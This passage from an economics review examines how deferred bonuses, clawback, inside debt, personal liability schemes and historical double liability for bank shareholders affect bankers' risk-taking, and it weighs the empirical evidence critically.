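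For a manager with poor prospects elsewhere, the result is less certain. The six-year bonus already pays such a manager more than it takes to keep them, and shareholders who want more care can offer a larger bonus or a later one. If the larger bonus is cheaper, a compulsory delay adds most to the cost of greater care, so shareholders will choose less care. In a family of examples from Hoffmann and colleagues, a slightly longer delay reduces care when each further year of survival is weaker evidence than the last, has no effect when the evidence stays equally strong, and increases care when the evidence grows stronger.

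A very long compulsory wait makes both kinds of manager less careful, because more care requires a larger bonus, and a larger bonus is more expensive to postpone. Suppose the manager's care is worth $15m to shareholders, who ignore losses that taxpayers would cover. Securing that care costs them $10.8m with a six-year wait and $18.5m with a fifteen-year wait, so they will pay for it only if the wait is six years. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that as the compulsory wait grows without limit, the care that shareholders pay for falls to zero. We can't tell from the model alone whether the three to seven years that Britain requires for bankers is moderate or already too long.

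### When clawback adds something

It may seem natural to add a rule that cancels the deferred bonus if the bank fails. In this model that rule changes nothing, because shareholders who have to wait will already make the bonus depend on survival. (What Hoffmann and colleagues call clawback here is malus, a cut to an award not yet paid.)

The rule matters only if it also covers salary. When the manager has good alternatives and the compulsory deferral period is long, shareholders shift some pay from bonus to immediate salary, which the manager keeps even if the bank fails. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that a rise in salaries after a new deferral rule could be a sign that the rule is too strict. Extending clawback to salary prevents this shift, so shareholders can't satisfy the manager without also giving them a strong reason to take care. A well-chosen deferral period can then produce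 the best level of care for society that is possible when nobody can observe care directly. The regulator would have to know how quickly evidence arrives in each type of job, and Hoffmann and colleagues thought a single rule for traders, managers and chief executives would backfire for some of them.

Deferral leaves shareholders as keen on risk as before and changes only how much it costs to make managers careful. In their summary of the work, Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators first require banks to fund themselves with more equity, so that shareholders bear more of the losses, and use moderate deferral only where that is not possible.

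von Thadden (2019), in *The economics of deferral and clawback requirements*, his comments on an earlier draft, objected that the model is mainly about effort, although the regulatory argument is mainly about risk-taking. He also pointed out that the timing results depend on the manager's impatience, which the manager may be the only person to know. If managers and shareholders discounted the future equally, waiting would cost nothing and the case against long deferral would largely disappear. The published version answers part of this by arguing that a manager who dislikes risk, or wants to spend steadily over time, would also find deferral costly. That seems right for a trader with a mortgage. It is less convincing for a chief executive who already has more money than he can spend, and whose pay a firm could probably postpone quite cheaply.

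### Making bankers pay debts and fines

The law professors Hill and Painter (2010) wanted to put bankers' existing wealth at risk as well as their future pay. *Berle's Vision Beyond Shareholder Interests* starts from the history of American investment banks. Most were partnerships until the 1980s, and their partners were personally liable for the firm's debts. Painter's grandfather, Sidney Homer, spent much of a decade paying the creditors of his own failed bond firm before he became a partner at Salomon Brothers. Salomon became a corporation in 1981, and Hill and Painter argued that it and its rivals took far greater risks once their managers had limited liability.

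Hill and Painter's main proposal would make any banker earning more than $3m a year liable for the bank's debts if it became insolvent. The banker could keep $1m and all future earnings, and the liability would last for about a year after the banker left. A banker with $40m could therefore lose $39m. Hill and Painter would not require proof of fault, because they thought an inquiry into who did what would let powerful divisions blame weaker ones.

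A milder version would revive assessable stock, which American banks commonly issued before the 1930s. Its holders could owe more money if the bank failed. Bankers would receive all pay above $1m a year in this stock, and if the bank became insolvent, they would owe the stock's value at the date of issue. If a banker had accumulated $12m of it, the stock would become worthless and the banker would owe another $12m, but could again keep $1m.

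These schemes largely solve the tracing problem in the deterrence condition, since a bank's insolvency is public and every covered banker pays. But the stake is still modest, since even $39m deters a $1m gain only if the decision adds about 3 percentage points to the chance that the bank fails two years later. Hill and Painter would reply that average losses are the wrong measure, because they argued that a banker cares most about what would be left. In their view, falling from $1bn to $50m may be less frightening than being left with $1m. If so, taking nearly everything from a moderately rich person may deter more than taking a much larger sum from a very rich one.

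The historical evidence for Hill and Painter's proposal is limited. They acknowledge that assessable stock failed to control the risks that banks took before the Depression. When the investment banks stopped being partnerships, they also changed in other ways, such as gaining access to far more outside capital. The proposal also excludes most ordinary injuries to outsiders, because Hill and Painter saw no reason to make bankers liable for harm unrelated to finance. Like inside debt, it takes effect only when the firm can't pay.

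Fines for illegal conduct could also trigger personal liability. Hill and Painter (2012) suggested that senior bankers pay a significant part of any such fine, perhaps out of the bonus pool. When critics called this collective guilt, Hill and Painter replied that they meant collective responsibility, since the same people share the profits when things go well.

William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, developed a fuller version in *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry* (Dudley, 2014). He noted that the largest American banks had paid well over $100bn in fines since 2008, almost all of it at their shareholders' expense. He proposed that senior managers and other important risk-takers hold part of their pay as deferred debt, which would act as a performance bond. This pool of debt would cover part of a large fine,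 and shareholders would pay the rest. If the pool fell below a set minimum, the bank would pay its managers less in cash until they had refilled it.

Dudley suggested different deferral periods for different problems. For a risky trade, deferral only has to outlast the trade, and the award can be in cash or shares. Misconduct can take many years to emerge, so he suggested that nothing vest for five years and that the award then vest evenly over the next five. If an equal part vests at the end of each year from the sixth to the tenth, the whole award is at risk from a fine in the fifth year, three fifths just after the seventh, and nothing after the tenth.

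The main advantage of Dudley's plan over inside debt is that a fine can be imposed for harm that leaves the bank solvent, including harm to customers and strangers.

Dudley also expected colleagues to watch one another, since each would lose money through another's misconduct. But this shared loss can also give them a reason to keep quiet. If the authorities have a 30 per cent chance of finding an offence on their own, reporting it saves the colleagues money on average only if it cuts the fine by more than 70 per cent. Dudley did want regulators to treat early self-reporting favourably, and whether his plan encourages honesty probably depends a good deal on how much they would reduce the fine.

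Young traders have little deferred pay to lose, so Dudley proposed putting their future careers in finance at risk instead. A trader who expects to earn $100,000 a year more in finance than elsewhere for twenty years would lose about $850,000 in present value, at a discount rate of 10 per cent, if permanently banned from the industry. Becker and Stigler's well-paid inspector is deterred by a similar loss, but dismissal alone is not enough if another bank will hire the trader. Dudley therefore wanted a register of past conduct that every financial firm would have to check.

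### How managers can undo the design

A manager who gives up safe pay for a stake that might vanish will usually ask for something in return, such as extra salary. This makes the bond more expensive for the firm but doesn't weaken it, because the manager receives the extra salary whether or not the harm occurs. The bond weakens when salary replaces part of the stake. If a bank cuts a deferred bonus from $10m to $4m and raises the manager's salary instead, the deterrent falls by 60 per cent.

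Insurance has a similar effect. If an insurer or the firm itself promises to cover 90 per cent of any forfeiture, the bond has to be ten times as large to deter the same decision. Hill and Painter asked whether bankers should be allowed to insure their liability or should have to surrender any payout to the failed bank's creditors. A manager can also hedge privately. Bebchuk wanted to forbid this for shares, but someone with deferred debt could hedge in much the same way by buying a credit default swap on the bank. A bond that depends on a named accident is harder to hedge, because few people would bet against a manager who can influence the outcome.

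The effect of borrowing to fund a bond depends on whether the manager must repay the loan if the bond is lost. Suppose a manager posts a bond of $10m but borrows $9m of it from a lender who can claim repayment only from the bond. The manager then has $1m at risk and the lender has $9m. An ordinary loan, which the manager must repay whatever happens, leaves the manager exposed to the full loss as long as the manager can pay. Ordinary loans could also make deferral work better, since a manager who can borrow cheaply against future pay has less reason to be impatient.

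Managers can also avoid losses by moving their wealth or leaving the firm. Hill and Painter expected bankers to put assets out of creditors' reach, which a bond posted in advance would prevent. They also worried that liability in insolvency would make executives lobby harder for a government rescue, so they would require bankers to contribute the same amount in a bailout as in a failure. Under Dudley's plan, deferred debt would remain at risk after a manager left, so managers could not escape a known problem by resigning. This protection fails if the new employer promises to replace whatever the old one cancels.

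### Who accepts the bond

Suppose a firm wants its chief executive to post a $10m bond, which a court will take if a specified disaster happens within a year or so. A candidate who thinks the chance of disaster is 2 per cent will want about $200,000 for accepting. One who thinks it is 0.1 per cent will want about $10,000. If the candidates are otherwise equal, the firm saves money by hiring the one who thinks the risk is lower.

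A bond can help a candidate who knows how to run the operation safely stand out, because that person has good reason to expect to keep the money. But an overconfident candidate will make the same offer, so the firm can't tell the two apart by their willingness to sign.

The overconfident candidates whom a bond may attract are also harder to deter, because managers act on the chance of harm they believe in. In the earlier illustration, a bond of $322m was enough to deter a reckless decision that raised the chance of harm by 1 per cent. If the manager believes the increase is only 0.1 per cent, the bond has to be about $3.2bn.

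Hill and Painter thought banks had recently tended to promote people willing to take large risks even when their own shares were exposed. Their plan could also drive out cautious people with savings to protect. They proposed letting older bankers shield more of their wealth, partly so that experienced ones would not leave. Dudley was more hopeful. He argued that risk-takers can work elsewhere, so the number who choose finance depends on what it rewards. He therefore rejected the idea that finance attracts risk-takers as motor racing does and that pay can't restrain them. His argument is plausible for people who enjoy risk and know they are taking it, but less so for managers who sincerely believe there is no risk, since little in the new terms would put them off.

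## Studies of companies and banks whose chiefs held debt-like pay

Few companies have asked a manager to post a bond, but for decades many have owed their chief executives large pensions, which are a form of inside debt. Researchers can therefore check whether companies whose chiefs held more inside debt took fewer risks. By most measures they did, but it is much harder to show that the pensions were the reason.

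### Putting a value on a pension

Before 2006, American companies did not have to report the value of their executives' pensions, so Sundaram and Yermack calculated it for the chief executives of 237 large companies between 1996 and 2002. A typical plan promised a yearly payment for life, equal to the executive's average salary and bonus over the last three or five years, multiplied by years of service and by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 per cent. A chief executive with average pay of $2m, 30 years of service and a factor of 1.6 per cent would receive $960,000 a year. Sundaram and Yermack reduced each future payment to allow for the chance that the executive would die before receiving it, and discounted it at the company's own long-term borrowing rate. Because riskier companies pay more to borrow, this method gives their pension promises a lower value.

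Chiefs' pensions grew quickly towards the end of their careers, from an average of $1.5m at age 51 to more than $10m at 65. When Jack Welch retired as head of General Electric, the company owed him $170m in pension and deferred pay. But he also held so many shares and options that his inside debt never exceeded 27 per cent of the value of his equity during his last nine years in the job, well below the company's own ratio of debt to equity.

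The relative debt ratio is the chief's personal ratio of debt to equity divided by the company's. A chief with $1m of inside debt and $8m of shares and options has a personal ratio of 0.125. If the company owes 50 cents for every dollar its shares are worth, the relative debt ratio is 0.25. The relative debt ratio is d/e in the theory, and it equals 1 when the chief holds equal fractions of the firm's debt and equity. Only 13 per cent of the observations in Sundaram and Yermack's sample were above 1. That share rose from 7 per cent for chiefs in their early fifties to 22 per cent for those in their early sixties.

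In 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to publish the present value of executives' pensions and the balance of their deferred pay. Most later studies use those figures. Researchers still have to decide what counts as the firm's debt, and the choice matters a great deal for banks. Van Bekkum (2016), in *Inside Debt and Bank Risk*, counted only a bank's borrowings and found a median relative debt ratio of 0.34 for chief executives, compared with about 0.5 in two studies of large non-financial firms. But the median bank in his sample had about $0.3bn of borrowings and $1.9bn of total liabilities, with deposits making up most of the difference. Counting all liabilities as debt would cut the typical ratio to roughly 0.05.

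In the earlier example, only a ratio above a third would deter the manager from the gamble between 130 and 50. The typical bank chief's ratio was about a third on the narrow definition and far below that on the wide one. The wide definition seems closer to the theory, since depositors or their insurer also lose money when a bank fails.

### Ordinary companies

Sundaram and Yermack measured a company's risk by its distance to default, which is how far its assets could fall in value before it defaulted, counted in standard deviations (typical yearly swings in that value). They set the default point at the company's short-term debt plus half its long-term debt. A company with assets worth 100, a default point of 70 and a typical swing of 10 has a distance to default of 3, which was about average for the sample.

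Companies were 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations further from default when the chief's ratio of debt-like pay to equity exceeded the company's ratio of debt to equity. If asset values followed a bell curve, a move from 3 to 3.35 standard deviations would cut the yearly chance of default from about 0.13 per cent to 0.04 per cent. Real defaults don't follow a bell curve, so these percentages show only the rough scale.

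Sundaram and Yermack compared each company with itself in other years, and in a separate test did the same for each chief executive, so a lasting difference between steady and risky companies cannot explain the result. A gradual change still could, because a company may mature while its chief's pension grows. They also had trouble showing what the chiefs did differently. They found that companies whose chiefs had the largest pensions had more credit-rating upgrades and spent less on investment and research, but their regressions on these patterns gave no significant results.

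Cassell and colleagues (2012) looked more directly at company policy, in a sample that included some financial firms. According to the summary by Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2010) in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, companies whose chiefs held more inside debt borrowed less, spent less on research and development, were more diversified, and kept more of their assets in forms they could sell quickly. This is roughly what Edmans and Liu's theory predicts for a manager with more inside debt.

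Wei and Yermack (2011) found that when a non-financial company first revealed under the new disclosure rules that its chief had a large pension or deferred pay, its share price tended to fall and its bond prices tended to rise. Bennett and colleagues report a similar reaction at banks. Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro found that the price of default insurance on 27 banks fell on average after the disclosures.

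The timing helps because investors already knew the day before whether a company was steady or risky. They then learned how the company paid its chief, and they seem to have concluded that it would favour creditors over shareholders. But prices on that day reflect what investors expected, and investors may have taken a large pension as a sign that the chief was cautious without thinking that the pension had caused the caution.

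### The pensions that lenders reward

Part of the disclosed total does not behave like debt. Anantharaman, Fang and Gong (2014), in *Inside debt and the design of corporate debt contracts*, separated the total into three parts and compared the terms of company loans taken out between 2006 and 2008. Companies whose chiefs had more debt-like pay borrowed at lower interest rates and with fewer covenants, conditions that restrict what a borrower may do.

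The whole effect came from supplemental executive retirement plans, which companies give senior managers on top of the ordinary staff pension. These plans are often unfunded, so a chief can lose the pension if the company fails. The ordinary staff pension had no such effect. The company puts money aside for it, and a federal insurer guarantees it up to a limit, so a chief can expect to keep much of it after a bankruptcy.

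Other deferred pay had no such effect either, but for a different reason. Executives can often invest it in shares, which makes it less like debt. They can also often withdraw it before they retire, so a chief who sees trouble coming before lenders do could take the money out. A pension that the chief can collect after three years likewise does little to reassure a lender with a five-year loan. Anantharaman and colleagues found that interest rates were lower when the chief could collect only after the loan was due to be repaid.

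Some companies put money for the supplemental plans into a trust. Creditors can still reach the money in most of these trusts if the company goes bankrupt, but Sundaram and Yermack describe a rarer kind that protects executives even then. The heads of Delta Air Lines and of American Airlines' parent company lost their jobs in 2003 and 2004 after disclosing that they had set up such trusts for themselves and other top managers. A researcher adding up executives' pensions would have counted these the same way as pensions that the executives could lose.

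In the loan study, then, lenders gave better terms when the chief would lose the deferred pay if the company failed, and when that pay stayed at risk for as long as the lenders' own money. This supports a narrower claim than that deferred pay in general makes managers careful. It fits the theoretical result that secured inside debt restrains managers less. It also suggests that studies which add all pensions and deferred pay together are mixing inside debt that restrains managers with pay that does little to restrain them.

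### Banks in the financial crisis

The crisis of 2007 to 2009 gave researchers an unusual chance to test the theory on banks. Companies had just published their pension figures for the end of 2006, and within two years many banks were close to failing.

Bennett and colleagues studied 371 American institutions, mostly bank holding companies. The average chief had $3m of inside debt and $41m of shares and options. Moody's, the credit-rating company, sells an estimate of the chance that a firm will default within a year, based on its debts and the behaviour of its share price. For the average bank, this estimate rose from 0.13 per cent at the end of 2006 to 3.21 per cent at the end of 2008. The estimate was 1.05 percentage points lower at banks whose chiefs' ratio of inside debt to equity was one standard deviation higher, using the logarithm of the ratio because a few chiefs had extremely high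 ones. The difference was about as large as the one associated with bad loans, and larger than the one associated with the bank's leverage.

The main banks of 36 of these institutions had failed by September 2011, and failure was less likely where the chief had held more inside debt. Share options and other equity incentives also predicted default risk when Bennett and colleagues tested them alone, but not once they added inside debt to the regression.

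The pattern was missing at banks with more than $100bn of assets, the ones whose failure would do the most damage. One suggested reason is that their chiefs were already so rich that a change in the mix of their pay hardly mattered to them. There were also few banks of that size, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

van Bekkum covered 319 banks and included finance chiefs as well as chief executives, since a finance chief may have more influence over how a bank manages its risks. The average bank's shares lost 53 per cent between July 2007 and March 2009. The loss was about 8 percentage points smaller where the chief executive's relative debt ratio was one standard deviation higher (again in logarithms), and the figure for finance chiefs was almost the same. Around 17 per cent of the banks disappeared from the stock market during the period. He used the prices at which their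 shares last changed hands or paid out, so that failed banks would not simply drop out of the comparison.

He also examined tail risk, meaning how far a bank's shares fell on their worst days. On the worst 5 per cent of days, the average bank's shares fell by at least 7.3 per cent, and by 11.1 per cent on average. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's ratio went with falls about half a percentage point smaller on both measures. The link was weaker, and not statistically significant, for a bank's losses on days when the whole financial industry was doing badly. Regulators care most about those days, because many banks may then need rescuing at once.

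Banks with more inside debt also had fewer bad property loans and smaller write-downs. From December 2006 to July 2007, before the crisis, these banks increased their repurchase agreements more slowly. Repurchase agreements are short-term loans backed by securities, and many banks later found that they could not renew them. This result comes from only about 100 banks, but it is some of the most useful evidence because it shows a difference in behaviour before anyone knew which banks would get into trouble.

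The two studies interpret income from fees and other non-interest sources in opposite ways. Bennett and colleagues found that banks with more inside debt earned more of this income relative to their assets. They saw services such as wealth management as a safer way for these banks to make up for forgone profits. van Bekkum found that non-interest income was a smaller part of these banks' total income, and took this as a sign that they had stuck to traditional lending. The findings could both be true, since one compares non-interest income with assets and the other with total income. But neither is strong evidence that a bank was cautious if both more and less of this income can be interpreted as caution.

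### Chiefs with more shares did no better

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no sign that banks whose chiefs owned more shares came through the crisis better. Those banks should have done better if the problem had been managers who ignored their shareholders. Bennett and colleagues report that banks whose chiefs held a larger fraction of the company in shares and options had lower share returns and lower profits from July 2007 to the end of 2008.

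This is what the theory of risk-shifting would lead one to expect. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz preferred another explanation. They argued that the chiefs took risks which looked good for shareholders at the time and then turned out badly. As van Bekkum notes, they found that the chiefs had not sold shares ahead of the crisis and lost a great deal of money in it. (Bebchuk and two colleagues gave a less innocent account of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, whose executives had already taken out large sums in cash.)

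If most chiefs did not see the danger, the case for inside debt is weaker too, because a pension can't deter a manager from a mortgage investment that the manager believes is safe. It might still encourage habits that help in a crisis nobody foresaw, such as less short-term borrowing. The slower growth in repurchase agreements fits this idea fairly well.

### Did the pensions cause the caution?

Inside debt and safety might go together for several other reasons. Older, steadier firms are more likely to have generous pension plans, and a chief's pension grows automatically with age and service. Cautious people may prefer jobs that offer a pension to jobs that offer options. A careful board may choose low-risk loans, a careful chief and a large pension.

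Because pay was measured in 2006 and risk in 2008, the crisis cannot have produced the pensions, but these explanations remain possible. Bank supervisors had already given banks with more inside debt better ratings in 2006, including for capital and management. Bennett and colleagues took this as a clue to how inside debt might have made banks safer, but the ratings would show the same pattern if well-run banks simply tended to offer pensions. They also found that banks with any inside debt, regardless of the amount, had lower risk. They explained this by saying that inside debt signalled a broader programme of risk management, which is close to saying that something other than the pension lowered the risk.

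(The bias could also run the other way. Sundaram and Yermack found higher debt-to-equity ratios among the chiefs of companies that borrowed more. If boards give more inside debt where the danger is greater, a simple comparison will understate its effect. But the pensions at those companies were no larger than elsewhere. Their chiefs mainly held less equity, so it is not clear that the boards were using pensions to reassure lenders.)

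It matters for policy whether pensions make chiefs cautious or mainly attract people who are already cautious. If they mainly attract cautious people, a firm that wants a cautious chief can still offer a pension and see who applies. But a law that forced every firm to offer the same pension would remove that sorting, and reckless managers would hold pensions without becoming less reckless.

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of pay with instruments, which are factors that change how much inside debt a manager holds but have no other connection with the firm's risk. If firms with more inside debt for that reason alone are also safer, the pay is probably responsible. Anantharaman and colleagues used state income tax as an instrument, because an executive in a high-tax state gains by deferring pay until after a move to a low-tax state, whatever the company's risks. Their results held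 when they used this instrument.

van Bekkum used the executive's age, because pensions grow with age almost mechanically. His results held up much less well. The table shows the chance of finding a link at least this strong, in either direction, if none really existed. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 0.05. (He reported one-sided figures, which count only links in the expected direction, so the numbers here are double his.)

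| Outcome, July 2007 to March 2009 | Chief executives, simple comparison | Chief executives, using age | Finance chiefs, simple comparison | Finance chiefs, using age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in share value | under 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| Volatility | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Threshold for the worst 5% of days | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Average fall on those days | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
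| Losses when the industry did badly | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

None of the ten estimates that use age as an instrument is statistically significant at the usual level, and two of those for chief executives point towards more risk rather than less. Van Bekkum replied, correctly, that instruments always give less precise estimates, and added that the results for finance chiefs were stronger. He argued that a hidden factor, such as a calmer local economy, should affect both jobs alike, so the difference between them is evidence against such a factor. But the estimates are so imprecise that the difference may be due to chance.

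If age raises pensions and pensions lower risk, banks with older executives should have been safer. Van Bekkum mentions in a footnote that age had no significant link with bank risk when he left inside debt out of the regression. He suspected that age was a weak instrument, although it predicted inside debt well. A more worrying possibility is that the inside debt that comes with age did little to reduce risk.

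Age may not be a valid instrument, since older people might run a bank differently for reasons unrelated to their pensions. Van Bekkum answered that these differences could raise or lower risk. Older executives might have learned from experience, or they might have less energy for monitoring risk and less training in modern methods. He also cited research in which the apparent link between age and dislike of risk disappeared with better controls. These points make a large bias less likely but don't rule it out.

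Bennett and colleagues had more success using age, age squared and state income tax together as instruments. Inside debt was still associated with lower default risk, and a statistical test found no conflict between the instruments. That test can detect one bad instrument among good ones, but it may miss several that are biased in the same direction. The tax instrument is also less convincing for banks in a housing crisis than for ordinary companies. Florida and Nevada have no personal income tax and had two of the worst housing crashes in the country, so their banks could have suffered more for reasons unrelated to pay.

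These studies are good evidence that companies whose chiefs hold more inside debt tend to be run more cautiously, but only modest evidence that inside debt causes the caution. The evidence for a causal effect is strongest in the studies of loans to ordinary companies, where researchers could separate pensions that a chief might lose from those that were fairly safe. A steady firm or a cautious chief would not obviously explain the different results for the two kinds of pension.

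More recent theory gives another reason to distrust the totals. In *When Does Linking Pay to Default Reduce Bank Risk?*, Colonnello, Curatola and Xia (2024) modelled a manager who loses a deferred account if the bank defaults but can choose how to invest it until then. Suppose the account holds $1m and the manager faces the earlier choice between a safe 100 and an even gamble on 130 or 50. If the account is in cash, the gamble cuts its average value to $0.5m. If it is in the bank's own shares, success multiplies its value by 2.5 and failure wipes it out, so the gamble raises its average value to $1.25m and the account encourages the risk it was meant to discourage.

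In the model, high borrowing and an expected bailout make this problem worse. Shareholders can also respond to compulsory default-linked pay by offering a bonus that rewards risk more strongly. Colonnello and colleagues therefore recommend a plain fixed claim that the manager loses in default and that does not otherwise depend on the bank's performance. Their paper contains no new data and does not settle whether the older studies found a real effect. It does help to explain why a large deferred balance might have none, and it agrees with the loan study about which kind is worth having. (The model has only one period, so it cannot show what the delay itself does.)

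### Acquisitions, taxpayers and strangers

Chief executives usually play a leading part in buying other banks, so acquisitions give a closer view of their conduct than a bank's overall results do. In *Better safe than sorry?*, Srivastav, Armitage and colleagues (2018) examined 101 acquisitions that 62 American banks announced between 2007 and 2012. Over the five days around an announcement, a one-standard-deviation increase in the buyer's relative debt ratio was associated with a 2.7 per cent rise in the value of its debt and a 0.91 per cent fall in the value of its shares. After the deal, the buyer's distance to default rose by about an extra 23 per cent.

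Srivastav and colleagues described the price changes as a transfer from shareholders to creditors, and found no effect on the bank's total value. The percentages don't fit that description very well. In a bank with $90 of debt and $10 of shares, creditors would gain about $2.40 and shareholders would lose less than $0.10. Most bank debt has no market price, so the researchers estimated its value from a model, which probably makes the direction of the result more reliable than its size. They also conceded that the board's culture or a chief's dislike of risk could explain both the pay and the safer deals.

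The study by Srivastav and colleagues also comes closest to measuring harm to outsiders. Deposit insurance works like an option that lets a bank's shareholders pass its losses to the public, and the option becomes more valuable as the bank takes more risk. They estimated the option's value before and after each deal and found that it grew less, or fell more, when the chief had more inside debt. So taxpayers may have benefited, although they had no part in setting the chief's pay.

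But taxpayers benefited because they backed the bank's creditors. These studies mainly measured default, volatility, asset quality and the price of debt, and none measured injuries to customers, neighbours or other third parties. A company can become safer for its creditors without becoming safer for third parties. If a chemical company postpones $10m of repairs, it keeps more cash and is less likely to default that year. But the delay may make a leak more likely, and if the company could easily afford the compensation, a leak wouldn't threaten the chief's pension.

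## Changes in the law on bankers' personal liability

A board that offers its chief a large pension, or a chief who accepts one, may already have been careful. A change in the law avoids much of this problem because it alters what managers can lose whether or not they or their boards want it to. Two such changes affected American bankers. One came from reforms to married women's property rights, which had nothing to do with banking. The other was the spread and later repeal of a rule that could make the shareholders of a failed bank pay for their shares a second time.

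### Bankers who married after the law changed

Under the common law, most of a woman's money and securities passed to her husband when she married, and his creditors could take them. In the nineteenth century, American states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. A banker who married under the new rules therefore had less of his household's wealth at risk than one who had married under the old ones.

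*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. The laws limited liability for newly married bankers but not for those who had married earlier. Two men could therefore run similar banks in the same state and year with different amounts to lose.

Suppose a banker owes $10,000 after his bank fails. He has $6,000 of his own, and his wife brought $14,000 to the marriage. If they married before the law changed, the creditors can collect the full $10,000. If they married afterwards, the creditors can take only his $6,000, and he is judgment-proof for the rest. (The figures are invented.)

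Koudijs and colleagues found that banks whose managers had married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They were also slower to recognise losses. A banker who admits that a borrower won't repay may have to raise new capital or close the bank, and a banker with less to lose risks less by waiting and hoping for repayment. In the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, these banks lost more capital and deposits than the others.

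The most obvious problem with this comparison is age. Men who married after a law changed were probably younger on average than men who married before it, and younger bankers might lend more boldly or know less about bad times. The laws may also have affected who married whom. Once a daughter's property was safe from her husband's creditors, a rich family might have worried less about letting her marry a reckless man. Banks with protected managers might then have been riskier because those managers were more reckless to begin with.

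But the effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Youth alone would not obviously explain that pattern, since the law made little difference to a young banker whose wife owned nothing. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because the result would look much the same if reckless men had married rich women. Still, the law would have had to change who married whom quite a lot, and a direct effect on the bankers' conduct seems the simpler explanation.

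This is probably the best evidence that a personal stake changes how a manager behaves. It isolates the effect of the managers' own liability, since the laws did not change the liability of a bank's other shareholders. However, the losses in question fell on the bank's creditors, and small banks in the 1870s were very different from a modern company.

### Paying twice for a bank share

A second form of personal liability, called double liability, applied to all shareholders in most American banks. If a bank failed, its shareholders lost the value of their shares and could also owe up to the shares' par value, a fixed amount printed on each share, often $100. Senator Sherman, who helped design the national banking system in the 1860s, wanted the rule to keep shareholders and directors out of hazardous business.

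The rule covered every bank with a national charter, while each state set its own rule for the banks it chartered. *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) reports that in 1910, 31 states imposed double liability, Colorado triple liability and California unlimited liability. By 1929, 38 states had double liability or something stricter.

Suppose the shares in the 100/80 firm have a par value of 20. If the even gamble on 130 or 50 fails, the firm is 30 short and the shareholders must pay 20 of that. Their expected payoff from gambling is (50 − 20)/2 = 15, less than the 20 they have without it, so they refuse. Any par value over 10 would be enough to make them refuse.

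Under double liability, the shareholders still accept the gamble with a 99 per cent chance of 130 and a 1 per cent chance of ruin, because their expected claim falls only from 49.5 to 49.3. Liability with a low cap can discourage gambles that fail often, but not ones that fail very rarely.

The official in charge of a failed national bank worked out the shortfall and ordered the shareholders to pay an assessment. The statute made them liable "equally and ratably, and not for one another", so a rich shareholder did not have to pay a poor one's share. If a bank with $100,000 of shares at par was $40,000 short, each shareholder owed 40 cents per dollar of par value. If the owners of a quarter of the shares had no money, the official collected $30,000 and the creditors lost the other $10,000.

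Courts enforced the rule vigorously, and more than 50 Supreme Court rulings upheld it. Mitchener and Richardson cite the law professors Macey and Miller (1992), who calculated that federal officials recovered $68.4m this way between 1865 and 1934. That was 28.3 per cent of the losses to creditors of failed national banks.

Double liability also gave owners a reason to close a weak bank while it could still pay its debts. Macey and Miller found that from 1913 to 1928 nearly three national banks closed voluntarily for every one that the authorities closed. The economic historian Eugene White, quoted in TheMoneyIllusion's *Eugene White on banking*, also reported that owners often closed banks by choice. These findings fit the theory, but every national bank had double liability, so the ratio can't show how many would have closed without it.

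### Banks with and without double liability

*The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) compares banks under different liability rules between 1900 and 1915. The sample included 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri, which had unlimited, double and limited liability. Under stricter rules, banks held fewer risky assets, and the value of both their assets and their shares varied less. They were also less likely to add risky assets as their net worth fell, which is when limited liability most encourages gambling. One weakness of the comparison is that the three states differed in many ways besides their banking laws. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* reports a similar pattern between 1878 and 1912, when banks whose shareholders had more to pay in insolvency seem to have taken less risk.

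Strict liability may also have kept people out of banking. Mitchener and Richardson note that, in data Esty collected from four states, fewer new banks opened where liability was stricter. Some of the banks that never opened would have been reckless, but others may have been sound, with founders who didn't want to risk their savings.

Mitchener and Richardson studied the repeal of double liability, using state totals of bank balance sheets from 1910 to 1955. They compared state-chartered banks with national banks in the same state, which faced the same local economy but followed federal rules. Under double liability, state banks held about 50 to 70 cents less in assets for each dollar of owners' capital, when the average bank held about $7. They could also lose a larger share of their loans before becoming insolvent, about 20.8 per cent compared with 19.2 per cent.

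These differences are modest, and states that repealed double liability usually changed other rules at the same time. At least 15 states ended it only for banks that joined the new federal deposit insurance scheme, and at least 12 required banks to retain more of their profits. Mitchener and Richardson estimate that, with full controls, the insurance requirement raised the ratio of assets to capital by about 0.5 and the profit requirement lowered it by the same amount. They conclude that exchanging personal liability for deposit insurance explains a substantial share of the later rise in bank borrowing. That seems too strong, because the ratio settled at about twice its pre-Depression level, and most of their estimates are much smaller than that increase.

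Mitchener and Richardson's result also depends on how they measured borrowing. They found that banks under double liability borrowed less but didn't hold more cash, whereas an earlier study by the economist Richard Grossman (2007) had found more cash but no less borrowing. They traced the disagreement about borrowing to a logarithmic transformation that Grossman had applied to the ratios. They reasonably called the transformation arbitrary, but they were wrong to claim that it doesn't preserve the order of the ratios, because it does for any ratios between 0 and 1.

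Borrowing may be a poor measure of a bank's caution. Double liability makes owners less keen to borrow, but it also protects depositors, who may then lend to a bank with less capital. Macey and Miller found that banks with double liability seemed able to operate with lower capital ratios than other banks. These banks may have looked riskier when judged by their capital ratios, even though their creditors were just as safe.

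### Disagreement about crises

The findings conflict most about general crises, when caution should matter most. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. In his data, states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, particularly in 1930. Goodspeed (2019) found almost the opposite for banks before 1863. Calomiris and Wilson (2004) studied New York City banks in the Depression, and Mitchener (2005) compared counties across the country.

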